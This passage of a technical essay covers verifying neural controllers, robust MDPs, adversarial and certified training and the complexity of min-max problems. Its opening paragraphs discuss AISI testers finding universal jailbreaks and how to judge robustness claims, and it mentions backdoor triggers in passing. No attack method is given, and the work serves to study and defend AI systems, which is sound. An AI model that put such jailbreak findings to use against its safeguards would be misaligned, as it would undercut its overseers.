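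These figures don't contradict Anthropic's result, because the systems, the testers and the standards for success may differ. But they refute the claim that no universal jailbreak exists for any of the systems AISI tested. Time to first discovery is a better way to compare such systems than pass or fail, since it estimates how much effort an attacker needs.

AISI's record also helps interpret its future results. If a team that has broken every previous system spends many times its usual hours on a new one and finds nothing, that is stronger evidence of robustness than the same result from untested volunteers. To judge such a result, outsiders need to know the hours spent, the testers' past success, their access to the system, the target requests and the exact version tested.

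## One policy that is safe in every environment

A backdoor trigger works on every input, and a network's users hope that none exists. The developer of a controller wants a claim with the same quantifiers to be true, namely that one policy stays safe in every environment. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *environment* is everything else that affects the outcome, such as the weather, other drivers or wear in a motor. Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

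- *One policy for all environments* (∃π ∀e): a single policy is safe whichever environment it meets.
- *A policy for each environment* (∀e ∃π): anyone who knows the environment can choose a policy that is safe there.
- *A reactive policy* (∃a1 ∀e1 ∃a2 ∀e2 …): the policy acts, the environment moves, the policy acts again after seeing that move, and no unsafe state ever occurs.

### Two environments and a safe probe

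The first section treated N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| as the error of a controller with setting x1. Suppose now that x2 is hidden and fixed at either 0 or 0.5, and that the error must not exceed 0.1. Each environment has a safe setting, x1 = 0 or x1 = 0.5, but no single setting is safe in both.

Now suppose the controller works in rounds and reads the error after each one, and that the limit is 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. The controller can start with x1 = 0.24. The error is then 0.24 if x2 = 0 and 0.26 if x2 = 0.5. Both are within the limit, and the controller can tell from the error which environment it is in, so it can set x1 = x2 from the second round on. Starting at 0.25 would also be allowed, but the error would be 0.25 in both environments, so the controller could not tell them apart.

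The controller has to remember what it learned, because the error is 0 in both environments from the second round on. A controller that sees only the latest reading can do without memory by choosing 0.45 instead of 0.5, so that a reading of 0.05 identifies the second environment. If the limit of 0.1 applies in the first round, memory doesn't help, because the controller has to act before its first reading. It would need a sensor that shows x2 in advance.

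A claim of the form ∃π ∀e is incomplete until it states what the policy can observe and remember. A team that tunes a separate controller for each of its test sites has evidence that each environment has a safe policy (∀e ∃π). To deploy the system at a new site, the team also needs a way to recognise what kind of site it is.

If x2 can jump between 0 and 0.5 after the controller has chosen, the error can reach 0.25 in every round, no matter what the controller remembers. If x2 moves by at most 0.1 per round and the controller sees x2's previous value, copying that value keeps the error within 0.1 indefinitely.

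A policy that reacts to the whole history is still a single object, so the reactive claim also has the form ∃π ∀e, where e is a whole sequence of moves. But π is then a table with an entry for every possible history, which can be far too long to serve as a certificate. If each quantifier instead ranges over a single short move, the quantifiers alternate once per round.

### How hard it is to find a policy

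A *safety game* models the reactive case with finitely many states. In each round the controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses the next state from those the action allows. The algorithm for solving the game starts with all safe states and repeatedly deletes those in which every action lets the environment move to an unsafe or deleted state, until nothing changes. The controller can stay safe forever from exactly the states that remain, by always choosing an action that keeps it among them. With some bookkeeping, the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of transitions.

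The list of states can be far longer than the description of the system. A machine with 100 on-off components has 2^100 states, although a short program may describe how they change. For games given by such a description, deciding whether the controller can stay safe forever is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. EXPTIME provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves this one either, and the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

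Requirements may also concern what must eventually happen, for example "every request eventually receives an answer". Such requirements can be written as formulas in linear temporal logic, and *reactive synthesis* is the task of constructing a policy that satisfies a formula in every environment. Pnueli and Rosner gave an algorithm in 1989 that takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, and the problem is complete for that class (2EXPTIME). The algorithm turns the formula into a machine that tracks whether the requirement is being met, which can have doubly exponentially many states, and then solves a game on those states.

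In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. A *robust* MDP only assumes that these probabilities lie in some set, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the difficulty depends on whether the set is *rectangular*, which means that the probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in the others. If the set is rectangular and suitably convex, an algorithm can approximate the best policy in polynomial time by working state by state. For general sets, finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is computing the worst-case reward of a given policy.

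For example, a robot passes one door with probability p and a second with probability 1 − p, where the same unknown p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Its chance of passing both is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.09. A rectangular model lets p differ between the doors, so its worst case is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This lower bound is valid, but it could lead a developer to reject a policy that is good enough.

A *multi-environment* MDP is a finite list of complete environments, one of which is the real one and stays fixed. The hidden x2 is an example. A rectangular model would let x2 change between rounds, which would make the probe useless. Raskin and Sankur introduced these models in 2014 and gave polynomial-time algorithms for two environments when the policy must succeed with probability 1. In 2023, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges proved that, for a list of any length, deciding whether one policy reaches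 a goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that the policy may need exponential memory.

The same question is EXPTIME-complete for MDPs in which the policy sees only part of the state. Multi-environment MDPs are easier because the hidden part never changes. The policy can keep a list of the environments that fit what it has seen, and that list can only get shorter.

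| Model | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game, all states listed | Can the controller stay safe forever? | linear in the number of transitions |
| Safety game, short description | Can the controller stay safe forever? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | Does some policy satisfy the formula against every environment? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Robust MDP, rectangular set | What reward can a policy guarantee? | polynomial, to a chosen accuracy |
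| Robust MDP, general set | What reward can a policy guarantee? | NP-hard |
| Multi-environment MDP | Can one policy reach the goal with probability 1 in every environment? | PSPACE-complete |

### Checking one step instead of unbounded time

A developer who has a policy has supplied the object that ∃ asks for. What remains is a universal claim about every environment and every future moment, and no simulation runs forever. An *inductive invariant* is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

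1. Every starting state is in I.
2. No unsafe state is in I.
3. From every state in I, whatever the environment does, the policy's next state is also in I.

By induction the system never leaves I, so it never becomes unsafe. All three conditions are universal claims about at most one step, so they can be passed to the neural network verifiers described earlier.

Take a system whose state is one number s, which should stay close to 0. In each step it changes to

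s′ = 1.2s + u + w,

where u is the controller's push, between −0.3 and 0.3, and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 that the controller can't see in advance. The system starts with |s| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe when |s| > 2. The policy pushes against the deviation with u = −s, up to its limit of 0.3. Two ReLUs compute this:

u = 0.3 − ReLU(s + 0.3) + ReLU(s − 0.3).

The set |s| ≤ 1 is invariant under this controller. If |s| ≤ 0.3, the next state is 0.2s + w, which lies within 0.16 of 0. If s is between 0.3 and 1, the next state is 1.2s − 0.3 + w, which lies between −0.04 and 1. By symmetry, the same holds for negative states. A system that starts in this set therefore stays in it for every sequence of disturbances. The full set of safe states, |s| ≤ 2, is not invariant. From s = 1.5, with w = 0.1 in every step, the state goes to 1.6, 1.72, 1.864 and 2.037, even though the controller pushes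 as hard as it can.

The deletion procedure for safety games converges slowly to the same set. The largest remaining state is about 1.83 after one pass, about 1.69 after two, and 1 + (5/6)^k after k passes. Because the states are real numbers, this value approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone who guesses the set |s| ≤ 1 can check it in one pass.

If a policy is safe, the states it can reach always form an invariant, but that set may have no description short enough to write down or check. Developers therefore look for invariants of a convenient form. A *barrier function* h describes one as the set where h(x) ≥ 0. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition for systems that move continuously, with velocity f(x, π(x)) under the policy π:

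∀x: h(x) ≥ 0 → ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x), for some fixed α > 0.

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes. Inside the set, h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as h approaches 0, and at the boundary h cannot fall at all. The verifier α,β-CROWN can check this because it adds the calculation of the gradient ∇h to the network as extra nodes.

A *control* barrier function leaves the action open, so its condition has the form ∀x ∃u. If the velocity depends linearly on u and the allowed actions form a polytope, some corner of the polytope is always a best action. Li and colleagues therefore replace "there exists u" with a maximum over the corners, so only ∀x remains. A box of m controls has 2^m corners, so this works best with few controls. The result shows that every state in the set has an action that meets the condition, but the deployed network may choose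 one that doesn't, unless a filter corrects it.

### Proving that a system settles

A *Lyapunov function* V also shows that the system approaches its target. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink in every step. Verifiers work on boxes, while the region where V shrinks is rarely a box. For a system that moves from x to g(x) in one step, Li and colleagues therefore check the following claim over a surrounding box B:

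∀x in B: V(x) ≥ ρ ∨ [g(x) in B ∧ V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)].

If this condition holds for some κ between 0 and 1, every start in B with V(x) < ρ leads to the target. In the one-dimensional system without disturbances, we can take V(s) = N(s, 0) = |s|, B = [−2, 2], ρ = 1 and κ = 0.1. For s above 0.3, the condition is 1.2s − 0.3 ≤ 0.9s, which is true exactly when s ≤ 1. For s up to 0.3, the state shrinks by 80%, so the condition holds there too. Without the exemption for V(x) ≥ ρ, the condition would fail at s = 1.8, which moves to 1.86.

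Li and colleagues also give a version for disturbances, which requires V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) is at most ν and ν/κ is at most ρ. The region V(x) ≤ ρ is then invariant, because a state with V = ρ moves to one with V at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ. In their example, ψ(w) = |w| and ν = 0.1, which gives ν/κ = 1 and just meets the limit.

The check is hardest near the target, where V and its change both approach 0 and loose bounds can't show whether V decreases slightly or increases. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes a version of α,β-CROWN that preferentially splits the box at the target, and uses bisection to find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

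Implementations also add a small tolerance, which can accumulate when time is unbounded. If a check allowed V to rise by 0.000001 in each step, V could rise by 1 over a million steps. The factor 1 − κ prevents this. Li and colleagues' example code uses κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.000001, so V cannot increase once it is above 0.00001. For continuous motion, they leave out a small region around the target. By the theorem, the system then enters that region in finite time and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

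### Counterexample-guided search

Someone still has to find the policy and its certificate, which is an ∃∀ problem. Counterexample-guided search replaces it with a series of questions that have one quantifier each. It proposes a candidate, looks for a case where it fails, adds that case to a list, and proposes a new candidate that works for the whole list. For the claim ∃x1 ∀x2: N ≤ 0.25 on [0, 0.5], it might start with x1 = 0 and find the counterexample x2 = 0.5, then try x1 = 0.5 and find x2 = 0. Only x1 = 0.25 works for both, and the search ends there because it has no counterexample. If the limit is 0.1, no x1 works for both cases, which proves the claim false. With real-valued candidates, the search may never end. With neural networks, candidates come from ordinary training, so a failure to fit the list doesn't prove the claim false. Li and colleagues found that the method often needs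 a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. By training directly on the verifier's bounds, they got a controller for a simulated drone that took a fifth of the time to verify. One reading of AI alignment research, from an online forum, applies the same loop to the claim "there is an alignment proposal that is safe in every plausible world". Researchers propose a method for building safe AI, imagine a world in which it would fail, and revise the method. Here people look for the counterexamples, and no one knows how good their search is, so running out of counterexamples doesn't prove the proposal safe.

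### What verifiers can prove about neural controllers

The VNN-COMP 2026 verification competition included two sets of one-step claims about controllers. Ladner and colleagues describe one network with 275 parameters and six inputs, for a drone moving in a vertical plane. Each of the 80 claims about it concerns a ring of states, c1 < V(x) < c2, and has a time budget of about 27 seconds. The other set has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each network combines the controller, the system's dynamics and a safety certificate, and its claim covers the entire bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that a new method cuts the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by over 50%.

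Other tools skip the certificate and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four of them on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. This table shows how long three tools took to prove some of the claims:

| Task | Hidden layers | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
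| Quadrotor reaches its altitude | 3 of 64 nodes | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | undecided |
| Robot avoids obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | undecided |
| Robot avoids obstacle, robust training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit | 2 of 256 | 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

None of the controllers in the 12 benchmarks has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, whereas VNN-COMP includes networks with millions of parameters. The difference comes from running the controller in a loop, where each step's computed set of possible states is slightly too large and becomes the input to the next step, so the excess grows. In one task, a controller balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in total. CORA proved the controller's safety claim only after shrinking each of the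 four ranges of starting states to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor claim only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

Training for robustness helped more than the choice of tool. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 parts for the robot with ordinary training and 25 for the one trained for robustness. Violations were much quicker to find than proofs. On two versions of a double pendulum, JuliaReach took 14 minutes to prove one claim and 0.4 seconds to refute the other.

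These proofs cover only the stated number of seconds. The quadrotor's controller might fail in the sixth second, and ruling this out would take a longer computation or an invariant.

### Choosing the set of environments

The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a pendulum whose controller updates its push every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum's angle stays in the required range. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation, but it models the controller as acting continuously. Both results can be correct because they concern the same network under different timing. An engineer who moved this controller to a faster processor so that it updated more often, expecting an improvement, could lose the guarantee.

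Another benchmark consists of nine small networks that advise a pilot how to avoid a collision. The aircraft must stay out of the danger zone for ten steps, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses at each step. The tools instead checked two versions, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the first version safe and found a violation in the second, so the original requirement fails. For 19.5 feet per second they proved both versions safe, but neither proof covers a pilot who mixes accelerations.

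A set of environments can also be too large for any one policy to be safe in all of them. In the one-dimensional system, suppose the state starts at 0 and the disturbance can take any value between −d and d at each step. From every state, two possible next states are 2d apart, so an invariant must be at least 2d wide. But the controller's limited force can only hold states within 5(0.3 − d) of 0, so an invariant can be at most 10(0.3 − d) wide. An invariant can meet both limits only if d ≤ 0.25, and for larger d no policy keeps the system safe. If the disturbance is instead constant and known, u = −w holds the state at 0 for any w up to 0.3. Therefore, when 0.25 < d ≤ 0.3, there is a safe policy for each constant disturbance but none for a disturbance that can change at every step.

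The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP has a different gap because it models the drone's dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's equations. A proof about this network also covers the real drone if the proof allows for disturbances at least as large as the network's errors. But the claim that the errors are never larger is itself a universal claim about a physical object, and measurements can support it only statistically.

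Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build this uncertainty into the guarantee. They use a record of past behaviour to calculate a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and then find the policy with the best worst case over that region. With at least the chosen confidence, the policy performs no worse than that worst case, provided that the system still behaves as it did when the data were recorded.

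## Min-max objectives and adversarial training

A developer who trains a classifier to resist small changes is also looking for one object that works against everything in a set. The object is the network's parameters θ (all its weights and constants), and the set contains the changes that an attacker may make to an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as an optimisation problem:

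min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a random input with correct label y, S is the set of allowed changes, E is the average over the data, and L is the *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. For a training set of n examples, the corresponding yes-or-no claim is

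∃θ ∀δ1 … ∀δn: the average of L(θ, xi + δi, yi) is at most τ.

The changes form a single ∀ block, so the claim has the form ∃∀.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network chooses a wrong label, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.1 therefore means that an attacker can succeed on at most 0.1/0.69, about 14%, of the examples. Mądry and colleagues are right that a worst-case loss close to zero guarantees robustness against every allowed attack, but their training procedure never computes the worst-case loss.

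### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats these steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start at a random allowed change and run projected gradient descent, the attack described earlier, to raise the loss.
3. Calculate how the loss at the changed inputs depends on θ, and move θ slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Adversarial training is similar to the counterexample-guided search in the previous section but takes less compute. It uses a gradient attack instead of a verifier, and it discards old counterexamples instead of keeping a list.

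In the example network N(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, adversarial training can raise the worst-case loss if the attack finds only a local maximum. Let x1 be the parameter, x2 the attacker's choice and N the loss, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5. At x1 = 0.1, the worst choice is x2 = 0.5, with loss 0.4. An attack that starts at x2 = 0.05 increases the loss by moving away from x1, so it stops at x2 = 0, with loss 0.1. The training step then lowers x1 to reduce that loss. If every attack starts at 0.05, x1 keeps falling until it is close to 0.05. Just above that point, the attack finds a loss of only about 0.05, while the true worst case has risen to about 0.45. Just below it, the attack moves to x2 = 0.5 instead, and the next training step raises x1 again. Random starts help here. At x1 = 0.1, a uniformly random start has a 20% chance of ending at x2 = 0, so five starts all miss the worst case with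 probability 0.03%.

For real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept an accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

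### Bounds on the worst loss

An attack evaluates the loss at one allowed input, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum. Verifiers give upper bounds:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss calculated from a verifier's bounds.

When each input may change by up to 0.1 from (0.3, 0.3), the maximum output of N is 0.2. An attack that starts at the centre never moves, because both ReLUs are at exactly 0, where common software sets the gradient to 0. Its result is therefore an output of 0. Interval bounds give each ReLU a range from 0 to 0.2, so they allow an output of 0.4. If the label changes at an output of 0.25, the classifier is robust at this point, but interval bounds can't prove it. If the label changes at 0.15, the classifier isn't robust, but the attack doesn't produce a counterexample.

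Adversarial training minimises the lower bound, which can become small because the network is robust or because it is hard to attack with gradients. *Certified training* minimises an upper bound, usually the one from interval bounds. If that bound is small enough, the network is provably robust at the training example. However, certified training also penalises robust networks whose bounds are loose, such as N with the label boundary at 0.25, and this reduces accuracy.

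In practice, training with interval bounds, the loosest common method, has produced better networks than training with tighter bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the smoother and more continuous loss that intervals produce, which gradient descent can follow more easily.

Recent methods minimise a mixture,

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

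The mixture can lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. This does no harm if the developer runs a verifier on the finished network, because training then only has to produce a candidate θ, and the verifier checks the universal claim. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports tests in which lowering α from 0.05 towards 0.0005 raised accuracy on both unchanged and attacked images. The share of images proved robust rose at first, then collapsed.

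### Results on CIFAR-10

In a standard test, an attacker may change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps out of 255. AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, measures empirical robustness, and a verifier measures certified robustness. Melis and colleagues and De Palma both first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student with the same architecture to imitate it while lowering an interval loss.

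| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under AutoAttack | Proved correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of the first 500 images |
| Student, De Palma | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Student, Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Interval loss only | 48.51% | not given | 35.28% |
| SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast outputs can change | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |

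The student of Melis and colleagues is correct and robust on between 35.84% and 36.69% of images. For De Palma's teacher, the share is between about 0 and 41.62%. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but nobody can currently prove it. Someone who needs a guarantee therefore has to use the student, although it misclassifies 46% of unchanged images.

The ranking of the ReLU networks in the last column means little. De Palma repeated training six times and got an average certified accuracy of 35.05% with a teacher and 34.89% without one, with 95% confidence intervals of about half a percentage point on either side. Melis and colleagues lead training on interval loss alone by only 0.56 points. The gain in accuracy on unchanged images is clearer, and so is SortNet's lead. At the smaller radius of 2 steps, Melis and colleagues' student network reaches 79.21% accuracy on unchanged images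 and 65.08% certified accuracy.

These networks are small because verifiers have to handle them. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8 steps, for a far larger network trained on many extra generated images. That result is empirical, so it gives no lower bound on the network's true robustness.

### The complexity of finding robust parameters

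Marro and Lombardi ask how hard it is to find robust parameters even for one input x. With the correct connectives, their decision problem is

∃θ: valid(θ) ∧ ∀x′ [ x′ is within ε of x → f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) ],

where a polynomial-time test decides whether θ is valid. They prove that this problem is Σ2P-complete for ReLU classifiers on fixed-precision inputs, while attacking a given classifier is NP-complete. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, finding robust parameters is therefore harder in the worst case than attacking.

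As the first section noted, their printed theorem has an implication after valid(θ) where it needs a conjunction. Their appendix supports the conjunction. The proof of membership in Σ2P requires θ to be valid, and one of the hardness lemmas writes the "and" explicitly, although a later corollary repeats the implication. The membership proof also has an "and" where it needs an implication. Under the ∀, it joins the distance condition to the others with "and", which would require every possible input to lie within ε of x. Both errors are easy to correct, and the theorem holds once they are corrected.

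The hardness proof starts from the same complete problem as the backdoor proof, ∃u ∀v ¬φ(u, v), where φ is a 3SAT formula. The parameters θ encode u and may only be 0 or 1. The inputs encode v, with values above ½ counting as true. The network gives the label 0 at the centre x = (½, …, ½) for every θ, and elsewhere it gives the label 1 exactly when φ(θ, v) is true. With ε = ½, the parameters are robust at x exactly when no v satisfies φ(θ, v). For the formula from the backdoor section, (u ∨ v ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬v), the parameter 0 is robust and the parameter 1 is not.

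The validity test is essential. If a developer may set every weight of an ordinary network freely, the answer for a single input is always yes, because a network that gives every input the same label is robust everywhere. In the proof, most of the network is fixed, and only a few values that must be 0 or 1 can vary. In practice a validity test could require a minimum accuracy on a list of examples, which rules out constant networks and takes polynomial time to check. The theorem shows that no efficient method handles every architecture and every such test, unless P = NP. It doesn't say that the networks people actually train are hard cases. (With real-valued weights of unlimited precision, the problem changes again, as the next section explains.)

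### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi also propose a defence, *Counter-Attack*, that does not change θ. Before answering on an input x, the system runs an exact attack on it with radius ε. If the attack finds a nearby input with a different label, the system flags x and passes it to a person or a slower model. Otherwise it gives the classifier's answer.

If an attacker moves x to x′, within ε, and the label changes, then x is an input near x′ with a different label, so the system flags x′. An attacker who moves an input by at most ε can therefore cause a flag but never an unflagged wrong label. (The printed theorem has a radius "greater than or equal to" ε, which should be "at most".) The example classifier changes its label at N = 0.25, and with ε = 0.02 Counter-Attack flags the 16% of pairs whose label an adversary could flip in an earlier example. The filter based on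 a Lipschitz constant, described earlier, returns "unsure" on almost exactly the same pairs and takes far less computation for this network. On a large network, a Lipschitz constant is usually a loose bound, so the filter would flag many more inputs than an exact attack.

An attacker with a larger radius ε′ has to find an input that has the wrong label and whose neighbours within ε all share that label. This is an ∃∀ question, and Marro and Lombardi prove it Σ2P-complete. Running the defence is NP-hard and beating it is Σ2P-hard, which reverses the asymmetry of training. Marro and Lombardi also show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, any defence that is Σ2P-hard to beat must take more than polynomial time on some inputs, because attacking a polynomial-time classifier is in NP.

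Worst-case hardness doesn't protect a network that is easy to attack. With ε = 0.02 and ε′ = 0.05, the attacker can move the input from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.15). The output falls to 0.2 and the label changes to "close". No change of 0.02 brings the output above 0.24, so Counter-Attack doesn't flag the wrong answer. The defender also has to run an exact attack on every input, including harmless ones, and some images in the verification competitions take more than 1,000 seconds. A heuristic attack is much faster and flags only non-robust inputs, but it misses some, and UG100 gives an idea of how many on small networks. A verifier that gives only lower bounds on the distance flags some robust inputs but passes no non-robust ones. Neither method helps against an attacker who benefits from causing flags, for example by flooding the people who review them.

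### When the order doesn't matter

The difficulty of refuting an ∃∀ claim is that it takes a reply to every candidate. For some problems a single reply defeats all candidates. Suppose L is convex in θ and concave in δ, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

min over θ of max over δ of L = max over δ of min over θ of L.

If no θ keeps the loss at or below τ for every δ, there is a single δ for which every θ gives a loss above τ. This δ is a *dual certificate*, which anyone can check by solving a convex minimisation problem. Gradient-based methods can also solve the whole min-max problem in polynomial time.

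The example network has min-max 0.25 and max-min 0, so the theorem must fail for it. The reason is that |x1 − x2| is convex in x2 as well as in x1. The attacker can close the gap by choosing at random. If x2 is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average output is

½·x1 + ½·(0.5 − x1) = 0.25

for every x1. The worst case is never below the average, so no x1 can guarantee less than 0.25. This one distribution does the work of the rule in the first section that named a different x2 for each x1.

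For neural networks, the loss isn't convex in θ either, so the order of the min and the max can still matter when only the attacker randomizes. If the developer also chooses the network at random, the order no longer matters, at least when both have finitely many choices. But a distribution over networks may be too long to write down, and its guarantee covers only the average loss against an attacker who can't see which network was drawn.

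Linear classifiers are an easy case because the inner maximum has a formula. For a classifier that computes w·x + b, the worst change within ε lowers the margin of a correctly labelled input by exactly ε times the sum of the |wi|. For common losses the resulting objective is convex in w and b, so convex optimisation can train a robust classifier. Awasthi and colleagues assume that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at radius δ and ask for a classifier that is robust at δ/γ with few errors. For linear classifiers, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves γ = 1. For thresholds of degree-2 polynomials, achieving γ = 1 is already NP-hard, and it remains hard to find a classifier with any constant error rate below a quarter. These classifiers can be learned in polynomial time without the robustness requirement, so the difficulty comes from robustness.

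### Local solutions and PPAD

Most training methods search only for points that no small step improves. For a min-max problem, such a *local solution* is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain more than a tolerance η by moving a distance of at most r. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that for smooth objectives and small enough r, such a pair always exists but finding one is PPAD-complete.

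PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line, and every problem in it always has a solution. End-of-the-Line concerns a graph with up to 2^N nodes, each named by a string of N bits. Two small programs compute the next and previous nodes for any string, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The all-zero string is the start of a line, and the task is to find any other end of a line. One must exist because a line with a start also has a finish, but walking along it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a game is also PPAD-complete, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. These problems are probably not NP-hard, because an NP-hard search problem that always has a solution would imply NP = coNP.

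Ordinary minimisation is much easier than min-max optimisation because each step of gradient descent lowers the loss, and the loss can't fall forever. Min-max methods have no such measure of progress. For example, suppose one player moves x to lower f(x, y) = xy and the other moves y to raise it. If both take gradient steps of size s at once, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + s² each time, so the point (x, y) spirals away from the solution (0, 0). Averaging the successive points fixes this for convex-concave problems, but not in general. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a method that uses only the values and gradients of f needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

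In their hard cases, the moves open to one player depended on the other's choice, which is not true of adversarial training. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended it to objectives as simple as f above, but still needed this dependence. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) removed it in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showing that finding a local solution is PPAD-hard even when each player can pick any numbers between 0 and 1.

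I think this result matters less for adversarial training than its motivation suggests. The training loop restarts the attack after every update to minimise the worst-case loss as a function of θ, whereas the theorem concerns pairs in which neither player can gain much from a small move. Finding such a pair is also poor evidence of robustness. For the objective (x1 − x2)², every pair with x1 = x2 is a local solution, because a step of length r raises the loss by only r². One such pair is (0, 0), from which moving x2 to 0.5 produces the highest loss possible. The result bears more directly on methods that update two networks together, such as generative adversarial networks.

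### Why defences keep failing

Marro and Lombardi suggest that their asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. Their examples include defensive distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples and a combination of weak defences. They add that attackers have advantages their theorem doesn't capture, because an attacker can study the finished model, can concentrate on one input, and doesn't have to preserve the model's accuracy.

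I don't find the complexity explanation convincing for these failures. A developer who couldn't find robust parameters would see a high loss and know that training had failed. These developers believed they had succeeded because the attacks they ran were too weak. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradients that gave attackers no useful direction. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Recent adaptive evaluations, in which testers design the attack around the defence, have again broken defences that looked strong against standard attacks. The problem in each case is the gap between the worst case and the lower bound that an attack provides, and this gap would remain even if robust training were easy.

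Robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy, even when measured with strong attacks. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. They count human vision as evidence against the first, since people classify photographs robustly, if imperfectly.

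On the second, they prove that if a robust classifier exists among a known list of candidates, the number of examples needed to find a nearly equally robust one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But their method may have to try every candidate. For networks trained by gradient descent, data does seem to be a limit. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that adversarial training keeps improving robustness on the training images long after robustness on new images has started to fall. For those networks, the optimiser had found parameters that resist the attack on the training images, so finding θ was not the main obstacle. Larger networks and more images raised accuracy under strong attacks on CIFAR-10 from 46% to about 74%, which fits this reading, as does the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity than networks that are only accurate.

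The third reason could still limit further progress. Bubeck and colleagues construct a classification task that a simple linear rule learns easily and for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier. This is stronger evidence about learning than Σ2P-completeness because it concerns randomly drawn data rather than a network built to be difficult. However, the construction hides the robust signal in a random low-dimensional slice of otherwise nearly identical noise, and no one has shown that photographs have a similar structure. SortNet's lead among certified networks came from a different architecture with no change in the data, which suggests that the fourth reason also still applies.

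## Claims about every small change to the weights

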